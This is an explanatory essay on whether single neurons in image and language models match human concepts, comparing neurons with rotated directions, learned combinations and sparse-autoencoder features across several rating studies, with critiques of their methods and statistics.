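In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the inspection of top images with a score computed over a whole dataset. They merged five collections of labelled pictures into one, Broden, with 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A pixel on the leg of a black cat, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

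They score each neuron in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's output at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these outputs exceed.
3. Enlarge the neuron's grid of outputs to the size of the image, and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the region that each label covers. The score is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers, added up over the dataset. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
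5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11, and the neuron counts as a dog detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of the same size need to share only 8% of their area to reach it. But a high threshold would exclude common concepts, because the neuron's region is so small. If a concept covers 10% of the area of the pictures, even a neuron that fires only on that concept can reach an IoU of at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affects the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

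The summary measure for a layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Ten neurons that detect dogs therefore add only one to the total.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels using raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took short human descriptions of AlexNet's neurons from an earlier study and counted a neuron as interpretable if raters agreed with its description. For those neurons, raters then saw 15 image patches with a phrase and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports that the raters did not know whether a person or the algorithm had produced the phrase.

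| AlexNet layer | Interpretable neurons | Votes for the human phrase | Votes for the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are a reasonable substitute for human descriptions in the last of these layers and a poor one in the first. The blinded raters compared labels from two sources for the same neurons and never judged a random direction, so the comparison between neurons and directions relies entirely on the automatic score.

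### Turning the axes

For that comparison, Bau and colleagues used the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. They rotated the neurons' axes together at random, keeping them at right angles to each other, and scored each new axis as if it were a neuron. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the number of unique detectors should have stayed about the same.

When Bau and colleagues fully rotated the axes, the number of detectors fell by 80%. (They plot the counts in a chart and state only the percentage.) They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they turned the axes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one for scenes and one for objects. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

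The rotation does not change the network's outputs, because it comes after the layer's ReLU and the next layer can undo it before doing anything else. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to use the rotated activations directly. They reset the top layers and retrained them, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore do about as well with axes that match far fewer human concepts.

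The rotation experiment also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. The best head detector that Zhou and colleagues found among the rotated axes had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best neuron's. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that activate a unit, reconciles the two findings in a similar way. It reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

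Evidence for a privileged basis also comes from comparisons that don't use human labels. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares image networks trained from different random initial weights. Their neurons match each other better than chance, and rotating the axes weakens the match. This holds even between networks with different architectures or training data. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separate networks to arrive at similar ones.

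How well neurons line up with concepts depends on how the network is built and trained. Bau and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's outputs during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% for the standard version, but it had far fewer unique detectors. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. They also widened the fifth layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 neurons to 768. Accuracy barely changed and many more unique detectors appeared, as the superposition hypothesis would predict if concepts had been competing for neurons. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more unique detectors.

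### What fixed labels miss

A neuron can respond to a clear concept and still fail the test because Broden has no label for that concept. Bau and colleagues recognise this, and it probably explains the poor results in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of neurons. A neuron that passes may still get a label that a person would not choose. For example, raters described one neuron as detecting windows, while the algorithm labelled it "chequered".

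The score can also make neurons look clearer than they are, because it counts only each neuron's best label. The number of unique detectors is therefore not a count of monosemantic neurons. In GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), neuron 225 in layer 4e is among the network's best dog detectors, but it also fires for horses. Neuron 759 is among the best aeroplane detectors, but it also fires for white ellipsoids. Dogs and horses arguably belong to one broader concept, but it is harder to make that case for jets and white ellipsoids.

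The threshold discards 99.5% of a neuron's outputs, which hides the neuron's other meanings. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds that a neuron's lowest and highest activations tend to need different kinds of explanation, and that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. Under the threshold, the ResNet-50 neuron that fires strongly for snow and weakly for dogs would be labelled only as a snow detector.

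### Better rivals than random directions

The rotation test refutes the claim that all directions are equally meaningful. But it doesn't show whether neurons are the best directions, because random directions are a very weak baseline. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction of length 1 gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16 in magnitude, so it mixes the responses of all 256. Its overlap with any other fixed direction is also typically about 1/16. Random directions would therefore score badly even if every concept had its own clean direction and no neuron matched any of them. The neurons' better score shows that they line up with concepts to some extent, which the superposition hypothesis allows.

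To find out whether some directions are easier to understand than single neurons, researchers have to search for good candidates. This was an open problem in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* reported having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep looking, based on results showing that networks trained for classification recover the underlying properties of their data up to a linear transformation. Such a transformation can mix the properties together, so the theory doesn't guarantee that each will have its own neuron.

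The simplest way to choose a direction is to use the labels. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found the AlexNet neuron with the highest IoU for each of the 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels that suited their test. They then fitted a weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer to mark the same concept, and compared the two on images not used for fitting. The combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, the figure was 88.1% in the fifth layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples, where the weights overfitted, or very small objects.

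These combinations were often small. In the fifth layer, combinations of 8 neurons marked materials and parts best, and combinations of 16 marked objects best, while colours needed 128. Single neurons also matched more than one concept. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might accept as a single concept, but some neurons were the best match for 20 or more concepts.

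For dogs and aeroplanes, Fong and Vedaldi also looked beyond the strongest examples, picking images at every tenth of the range of nonzero scores. The combination marked a sensible region in most of these images, even near the bottom of the range, while the best neuron did so only towards the top.

A win for combinations was likely from the start, since a single neuron is just a combination with one non-zero weight. Moreover, the researchers began with the concept and fitted the weights to it. This shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it in that form, or that someone who came across the direction without its label would recognise the concept. (In the marking task the combinations are not strictly directions either, because Fong and Vedaldi applied a threshold to each neuron before adding them up.)

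Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for directions without using labels. They reasoned that a patch of an image shows only a few of the many possible concepts. Starting from the neurons' axes, they looked for a rotation that made only a few axes active at each position, and used Broden's labels only to score the result. One of their two measures adds up the IoU of every axis, and the other increases with the variety of labels matched. On the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, the learned axes scored higher than the neurons on both measures. On VGG16, another classifier, they scored higher on the first and about the same on the second.

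This test is fairer in one respect, because the new set has exactly as many axes as the layer has neurons. But it also favours the learned axes, because the search learned a threshold for each one while the neurons kept the fixed threshold of 0.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from better thresholds rather than better directions. The result also depends on a term in the search that penalised axes for never being active. Without it, the learned axes scored much worse than neurons on the first measure.

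### Scoring directions by image similarity

Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index takes the five images that activate a neuron or direction most and averages how similar they are to each other. Their main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how two images activate the layers of an already trained image network, weighted to resemble human perception. Because the index doesn't use fixed labels, a neuron or direction can score highly for a concept that has no label in any dataset.

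They validated LPIPS against people's choices in a forced-choice experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. They replaced each participant with a simple rule, which picks whichever of the two new images is more similar to any of the nine that activate the neuron strongly. They measured the rule's agreement with people by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest AUC was 0.71, in the early layers of ResNet-50, and it was lower in later layers.

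The agreement is modest, and it covers only neurons, because Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants no other directions. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to an early layer. They also switched to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, while the network in the human experiment was trained on the much larger ImageNet. They recruited no new raters, so the scores for directions below are predictions of what people would find clear.

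Klindt and colleagues compared the early layer's 256 neurons with directions from several methods, of which K-means clustering did best. Its directions had a higher average index than the neurons. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no visible difference, so the advantage over neurons is not just a result of having more directions to divide the concepts among.

They also split the neurons into a clearer half and a less clear half, and ran K-means on each half. The directions from the two halves scored about equally well, so the less clear neurons evidently carry patterns about as coherent as the others, though a person can't see them by examining one neuron at a time. When they added pairs of neurons together, most of the sums were less clear than the clearer neuron in the pair, but a good fraction were clearer. Neurons that were already clear gained least.

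The best SAE also scored higher than the neurons but lower than K-means, with a mean index of −0.0188 against −0.0159 for K-means (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary). This is weak evidence about later SAEs, because Klindt and colleagues used the early design of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge and trained it on activations from 50,000 images, a tiny fraction of the data that Bricken and colleagues used.

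The test may also favour K-means. K-means groups images that activate the layer in similar ways, and the index is higher for groups of images that activate another network in similar ways. Early layers of image networks respond largely to colours and textures, so a method that groups images by these properties should score well. In some of their analyses, Klindt and colleagues also rank images by how close they are to the centre of a cluster. Closeness to a point isn't a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so the best-scoring features in those analyses are not strictly directions.

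One of their own control experiments also supports this. They repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights, and K-means already beat the neurons. An untrained network has learned no concepts that it could store in superposition, so at least part of the gap must come from the images and the method. Training did change what the units responded to. Colour was the best predictor of activations in the untrained network, and object class became a better predictor after training.

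Like older methods, the index leaves out weaker activations. Klindt and colleagues therefore also ran the automated forced-choice task on images from further down the activation range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and K-means directions, but it was higher for the directions at every level of difficulty. The difference was largest when similarity was measured by colour, smaller with LPIPS, and smallest when it was based on object class. The evidence for directions is therefore weakest for object classes, the kind of concept people would most like to find.

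Image similarity can also understate or overstate how easy a unit is to understand. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to several kinds of ball. A person would name that concept immediately, but the pictures look quite different and could get a low similarity score. Five pictures with the same blue background could get a high score even if the unit responds to something else they happen to share.

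### The same method on brain recordings

Klindt and colleagues also applied K-means to brain recordings. The first set was recorded from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects, while the animals viewed 447 faces and 932 other objects. The clusters included ones for faces, round objects and keyboard keys, and were easier to predict than individual sites in the automated forced-choice task.

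A second set, of 159 neurons in a face area, is a harder test for the population view because Higgins and colleagues (2021), who first analysed it, concluded that individual neurons there encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters did better than single neurons on the forced-choice task. The clusters also matched the separate properties more closely, as measured against 400 artificial networks that Higgins and colleagues trained to separate such properties. So some neurons may well match meaningful properties, as the original study found, but combinations of neurons match them better.

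These results are less well validated than those for the image network. The check against human judgements worked only for early layers, which respond to simple visual properties, but the inferior temporal cortex is late in the visual system. No one judged whether the clusters were clearer than the neurons.

The third set was brain scans of eight people who each viewed at least 9,000 photographs. The scanner measures voxels, small cubes of tissue that each combine the activity of many neurons. Clusters again scored higher than single voxels in every visual area that the researchers tested in the first participant. Clusters also matched better between people, and between sessions with the same person. Because a voxel combines many neurons, its low score is not evidence that the neurons inside it are hard to interpret.

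## The first blinded comparison of features and neurons in a language model

The scores that favoured learned directions in image networks came from formulas, which at best approximate human judgement. Bricken and colleagues instead had a person rate features and neurons from their small language model without telling him which were which. They chose this design partly in reaction to a study Anthropic had published a year earlier, which compared neurons only with other neurons.

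### Neurons judged by their strongest examples

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build transformers whose neurons would be easier to understand. (Several of them also wrote the toy-model paper.) They replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. If one neuron is at 4 and three others are at 0, SoLU leaves the 4 almost unchanged. If all four are at 1, each drops to 1/4. A concept with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a concept spread over many neurons is weakened. On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer norm, which rescales the layer's outputs, restored the performance.

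To test whether the neurons had become clearer, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, drawing 60 neurons at random from each model. Three of the authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron they typically had 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens that strongly activated it shaded in red. They spent a minute or two looking for a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

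In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators found an interpretation for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons in each group, that 9-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 25-point gap across the four smaller sizes is more than five times its standard error. The researchers also tested a 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but without SoLU, and its result was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

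About a third of the neurons in ordinary language models appeared to have a meaning at first glance, and this fraction hardly changed between models with 1 layer and models with 64. This figure matters more here than the effect of SoLU.

That third could be too high or too low. Raters might have made sense of more neurons if they had had more than a minute or two. But they saw few inputs on which a neuron did not fire, so they could easily have accepted explanations that were too broad. They also saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly. They were especially worried about using it to judge a method like SoLU, which can make strong activations easier to interpret without doing the same for weak ones.

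The original paper already contained a sign of this. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. Unrelated examples were much more common after the layer norm than before it, mostly among the weak activations. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the result fits the researchers' suspicion that the layer norm lets the model bring back the concepts SoLU had shrunk.

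The share of ordinary neurons that counted as interpretable also depended on the rater. One rater accepted about 20% of them and the other two each accepted about 40%, although all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the raters discussed this after unblinding, the first seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore weak activations.

### What the rater scored

Bricken and colleagues began with the 4,096 features of their main dictionary. They excluded 168 that never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. That left 3,636 features to compare with the layer's 512 neurons.

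The rater, Adam Jermyn, scored a random selection of 162 features and neurons. Using the 11 equal intervals of activation described earlier, he separately scored 412 intervals, or about 2.5 per unit.

He also saw how each unit affects the model's output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. In a model with only one layer, a unit's effect on these scores is close to a fixed list of numbers, one for each token. For the Arabic-script feature, the highest numbers are mostly for Arabic characters and fragments of them.

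The rubric first asks the rater to form an interpretation of the unit, using the tokens whose scores it raises and the examples from all its intervals. The rater then answers five questions. Suppose a unit fires on the names of months and mainly raises the scores of numbers, as in "March 15". It also slightly raises the scores of a few unrelated tokens. In a strong interval, every example is the name of a month. In a weak one, more than half are other uses of "may" and "march". A rater might score the two intervals like this:

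| Question | Points available | Strong interval | Weak interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 | 5 | 2 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| If some of those do not fit, is the effect on them clearly smaller? | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
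| Total | 14 at most | 13 | 10 |

The available points add up to 15, but no unit can score more than 14. A unit with full marks on the third question has no ill-fitting tokens, so it cannot earn the point for the fourth.

### The scores

The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered a unit "quite interpretable" if it scored above 8. They describe this threshold as very subjective, but the gap between the medians is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters.

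Jermyn found that features matched his interpretations more consistently in their strong activation intervals than in their weak ones. For the Arabic-script feature, 98% of tokens are in Arabic script when its activation is above 5, but only 25% are when it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would show up mainly in weak activations. They also say they don't believe their features are completely monosemantic.

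The median score of 0 for neurons is compatible with the earlier ratings, because if only a third of neurons suggest a meaning, the median neuron doesn't. But a median of 0 doesn't justify Anthropic's reference to "the fact that individual neurons were uninterpretable" in its announcement of the results of Bricken and colleagues, because almost half of the neurons could have scored above 0 without changing the median.

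A neuron can also score low for different reasons. Its examples may look random, or they may fall into several clear groups, as with the neuron that fires for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who could name all four groups would know a good deal about when that neuron fires, but the rubric gives credit only for a single specific interpretation. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a related criticism of SAE research, arguing that ranking features by how well people can explain their activations assumes that each feature should have a single meaning.

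That assumption is reasonable if the aim is to find units that a person can use one at a time. But it means the study measured how often a unit has one clear meaning, not how much a person could learn about the layer by studying its neurons patiently.

### How much of the gap could come from the design

Jermyn had a stake in the outcome because he was an author of the paper, and he had also created the rubric with his colleague Nick Turner. He was the only rater, so the study could not measure how far another rater would have agreed. The earlier study suggests that scores for neurons could depend a great deal on the rater. But even the two more lenient raters in that study rejected about 60% of the ordinary neurons, and they looked only at strong activations. A more lenient rater than Jermyn would probably have found a smaller gap between features and neurons, but still a gap.

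The display may have revealed which items were features and which were neurons, despite the blinding. In a separate test on randomly chosen text, Bricken and colleagues found that features were inactive on an average of 88% of tokens, compared with 54% for neurons. Their published displays show each example with four tokens on either side. At those rates, about four of the eight surrounding tokens would also activate a typical neuron, but only about one would activate a typical feature. If Jermyn's display marked these weaker activations too, he could have learned to recognise neurons by the number of marked tokens.

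This is only an inference from the numbers. The rates for random text may not hold near a token that activates the unit, and a rater who can guess the condition may still score it fairly. A study could check the blinding by asking the rater to guess after each item whether it was a feature or a neuron. If about half the guesses were right, the blinding worked.

The effective sample is smaller than 412, because intervals from the same unit share an interpretation and so are not independent. Judging by the rubric's wording, only the second question is about the interval itself, so two intervals from one unit should differ by at most 5 points. If the scores of intervals from the same unit have a correlation of 0.8, 412 intervals contain about as much information as 184 independent ones. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and explain that this kind of scoring takes a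 lot of work.

Even so, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The text of the paper does not give the number of neurons among the 162 units. Even if there were only 40, and this rater would give a 0 to just a quarter of all the neurons in the layer, the probability that at least half of a random 40 would get a 0 is less than one in a thousand. The sample is too small to estimate the share of clear neurons precisely, but it is large enough to show that many are unclear to this rater.

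Leaving out the 168 features that never fired makes no difference, since there was nothing to rate. The other 292 excluded features did fire, but very rarely, and few features of this kind make sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues did not exclude any neurons on similar grounds. If they had included the rare features and all of them had scored 0, these features would have made up about 7% of the set. The new median would then have been the score at the 46th percentile of the old set, which was probably close to 12.

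The rubric gives an advantage to units with narrow meanings and tidy effects on the output, which are worth up to 3 points each. Features tend to be narrower than neurons, and a neuron that fired for all foreign-language text would lose points for breadth even if its meaning were obvious. But these two questions alone can't account for the gap. A feature interval that scores 12 must have at least 6 of the 8 points for confidence and consistency, and the median neuron has none.

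The question about effects on the output is also one of the design's strengths. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them. If a feature fires on Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely, the SAE was not simply trained to produce that agreement. The check would have been stricter if the rater had formed his interpretation from the inputs alone. Under the rubric, he was supposed to use the effects on the output to form his interpretation, and then judge whether those same effects were consistent with it.

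### What the neurons were up against

Most of the features were readable and most of the neurons were not, but the features describe only part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit that the layer gives its predictions, an estimate they consider optimistic. With a dictionary of 131,072 features it lost only 5.5%, but the rated features came from the smaller dictionary behind the 21% figure. The 512 neurons lose nothing, because they make up the whole layer.

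A feature can also be easy to understand because the SAE has picked up a pattern in the text, whether or not the model uses that pattern. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by comparing the real features with features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The features from the shuffled model scored lower when rated by hand, but not on one of the automated measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later found the same problem in other models.

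The ratings did not include other directions, such as random ones or those from PCA. They show that this SAE's features were clearer than this layer's neurons, but not how much of the improvement came from looking for sparse features. Random directions would have been a useful baseline, as they were in the rotation experiment on AlexNet. But if they had also had a median of 0, the bottom of the scale, the medians could not have shown whether neurons were clearer than random directions.

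The model is also unusual in having a single layer and in being trained on 100 billion tokens, far more than such a small model needs. The researchers hoped the extra training would produce cleaner features. They chose one layer partly because it makes a unit's effects on the output easy to read. They note that this choice may also make the results less likely to hold for deeper models, where a unit can act through later layers and the list of logits shows only some of its effects.

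In the ratings by Elhage and colleagues, the share of ordinary neurons that looked interpretable was about the same at every model size. This offers little support for the idea that larger models might have clearer neurons, since each neuron could then have fewer roles. Neurons can also be judged by how useful they are for tracing how a model produces its outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for this purpose.

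### Neel Nanda's replication

In an invited comment included in the paper, Neel Nanda, who was not involved in the study, says its core results seem to replicate. He specifies which results in a longer account, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer transformer, with 2,048 neurons and a different nonlinear function. The SAE had 16,384 features, so its expansion factor was also 8, but he used about a quarter as much training data.

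Nanda looked at the first eight features that were not extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. One fired on words in headlines and titles, and raised the probability of tokens that begin with a capital letter. Another fired on phrases such as "and I", and raised the probability of "'ll". He says he did not study this rigorously. With a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable features could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

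He did not repeat the human study, use a rubric or blinding, or rate any neurons for comparison. His work is good evidence that the method can find clear features in a model trained outside Anthropic, but not that features are clearer than neurons. One of his examples is slight evidence against that, because a single neuron dominated the main feature he reported, so a researcher who studied neurons might have found it too.

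The replication also shows that leaving out rare features can matter much more than it did in the original study. About 60% of Nanda's features were in a very rare group that he could not interpret, compared with 7% in the original. He counted any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, a looser threshold than one in a million. He suspected the difference came from his simpler way of restarting features that had stopped firing. If a rater had scored all of his features, the median score would have come from this group, and the SAE would have looked about as unreadable as the neurons did.

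Whether that verdict would be fair depends on how the features are counted. Nearly all of the rare features had almost the same encoder weights, so the SAE had in effect learned one mysterious direction almost 10,000 times. Removing these features only reduced the share of the layer's benefit to the model that the SAE recovered from 92% to 91%. A rating study that counted every feature equally would give this one direction more weight than all the others combined. A study that left it out would cover only the part of the dictionary that worked.

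## Later ratings of language-model features by crowdworkers and research teams

Ratings from one person on a one-layer model are limited evidence. Later teams used more raters and larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters, but most tested whether a new kind of SAE produces features as clear as the old kind, rather than whether features are clearer than neurons. One team did ask outside raters to score features and neurons from the same language model, though its "neurons" were not neurons in the usual sense.

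### Random units and units that matter for a task

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for small sets of features that account for particular behaviours of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. In each layer, they trained SAEs on the output of the MLP block, the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), and the residual stream. They asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and "neurons" from 0 to 100.

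For each unit, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages with the unit's activations shaded in blue. They wrote a description of the unit before scoring it.

Some of the units were random and others came from circuits for two tasks. In the agreement task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do", because the verb belongs to the athlete. The other task uses a classifier, built on the model's activations, that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. For each task, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the output would change if they altered each unit's activation, and gave raters the 30 features and 30 neurons with the largest effects. The mean scores were:

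| Units | "Neurons" | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Agreement circuit | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Profession-classifier circuit | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher in every row. Marks and colleagues call the difference significant but don't name a statistical test. They also don't report how many people took part, how many units each person rated, how many random units there were, or whether the raters knew which units were neurons.

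If each group had 30 units, and scores within a group had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two groups' average scores would have a standard error of about 8 points. On these rough assumptions, the 20-point gap between random features and random neurons would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 9.5-point gap between random features and those in the agreement circuit could easily do so.

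Features from the classifier's circuit scored much higher than random features, while neurons from a circuit scored barely higher than random neurons. The features that matter for a particular behaviour may therefore be clearer than average, which would help anyone trying to explain that behaviour. But the subject matter probably helped, since many features in the classifier's circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which almost anyone could recognise. Random samples may also include features that hardly ever fire, which people can seldom explain, whereas a feature can only enter a circuit if it fires on the task's inputs.

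Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a unit by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This could have lowered the scores in the agreement circuit if raters saw no common topic, or raised them if raters were confident in a wrong description. The scores measure how well people felt they understood a unit, and Marks and colleagues report no test of the raters' descriptions on new text.

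The word "crowdworkers" is a little misleading, because Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, whose members they describe as machine learning researchers. The raters probably knew what a sparse autoencoder was and what its supporters expected it to do. Marks and colleagues say the choice of raters certainly influenced the results, and they expect ratings from a random sample of people to vary more.

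### What the raters saw as neurons

The larger problem is which neurons the features were compared with. *Sparse Feature Circuits* defines a neuron, in a footnote, as any direction along an axis of the model's activation space, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The examples in its appendix come from the MLPs, the attention output and the residual stream, where the SAEs were trained. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit research used the MLP's output as its neuron baseline, and that the axes of that output are not a privileged basis.

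In Pythia-70M, each MLP block has 2,048 hidden neurons but outputs only 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 2,048 neurons. Even if every hidden neuron had a single clear meaning, a rater looking at one output number would see a mixture of those meanings.

Output numbers also go negative as readily as positive, whereas a hidden neuron in this model can barely go below zero because of its nonlinear function. A rater may therefore have two patterns to explain for an output number. One example in the appendix is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens, in which Marks and colleagues could find no common theme.

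The scores for "neurons" are therefore closer to scores for arbitrary directions, a baseline that the ratings by Bricken and colleagues lacked. They suggest that the directions an SAE finds are clearer to people than arbitrary ones, but they provide very little evidence about whether SAE features are clearer than MLP neurons.

Marks and colleagues tried to interpret the neurons in the classifier's circuit to decide which ones to remove, but gave up because they could make sense of essentially none of them. Raters still gave these neurons an average of 36.0, the highest of the three neuron scores, so people seem to give scores in the thirties to units they don't understand. If so, the average random feature, at 52.8, is less than a third of the way from there to 100. This is much less impressive than the median of 12 out of 14 in the one-layer model, although the two studies differ in almost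 every respect, including the raters, the scale and the SAEs.

### Pairing the ratings

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues ran a more careful rating study in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), but it compared two types of SAE and did not include neurons. Gated SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, and the researchers wanted to know whether their features were harder to understand.

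Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came from MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, in five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. Raters saw them in random order, without knowing which type of SAE, layer or part of the layer each came from. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether some explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, especially in its strongest examples.

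Raters knew which features came from Gemma's attention outputs, because a debugging issue meant they judged those features separately. They still didn't know which type of SAE had produced each feature, so this one lapse in blinding should matter little for the comparison between SAE types.

Raters differ in strictness, and some layers are harder to interpret than others. To keep these differences from obscuring the effect of SAE type, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared labels in pairs. Each pair covered one feature from a gated SAE and one from an ordinary SAE, judged by the same person and taken from the same site and layer of the same model. They scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2.

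Suppose a strict rater and a lenient one each judge a pair of features from three layers:

| Rater | Layer | Ordinary | Gated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lenient | 3 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The strict rater gives low labels to both types, so subtracting one label from the other mostly cancels out the strictness. The average difference is 0.5 in favour of the gated SAE.

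The Wilcoxon signed-rank test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The two zeros take ranks 1 and 2, the three differences of size 1 share ranks 3 to 5 and so count as 4 each, and the difference of 2 takes rank 6. The test then drops the zeros. Ranking them first is a refinement by the statistician John Pratt, and it matters here because a scale with three labels produces many ties. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, while the negative difference has a rank of 4.

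If the type of SAE had no effect, each of the four remaining differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. That gives 16 equally likely combinations of signs, and the positive ranks add up to 14 or more in 4 of them. The p-value is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, which is very weak evidence for the gated SAE.

The real study had 171 pairs. The average difference was 0.13 in favour of gated SAEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. That difference is equivalent to about one feature in eight moving up by one label. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage for gated SAEs. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.12.

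Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, but that the study can't show they are better. This is fair, since gated features are no worse even at the bottom of the interval. The ordinary SAEs also had 50% more features, to make up for the extra computation that gated SAEs need in training. SAEs with more features tend to have narrower ones, which may have helped the ordinary SAEs.

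The gated SAEs' advantage varied by site. It was 0.40 for MLP outputs (p = 0.003), but the differences for attention outputs (0.05) and the residual stream (−0.07) were not distinguishable from zero. The researchers broke the results down by site in a follow-up analysis, so a new study is needed to confirm the figure for MLP outputs. They also found weak evidence that the raters labelled features differently, which they take as a sign that the judgements are still partly subjective.

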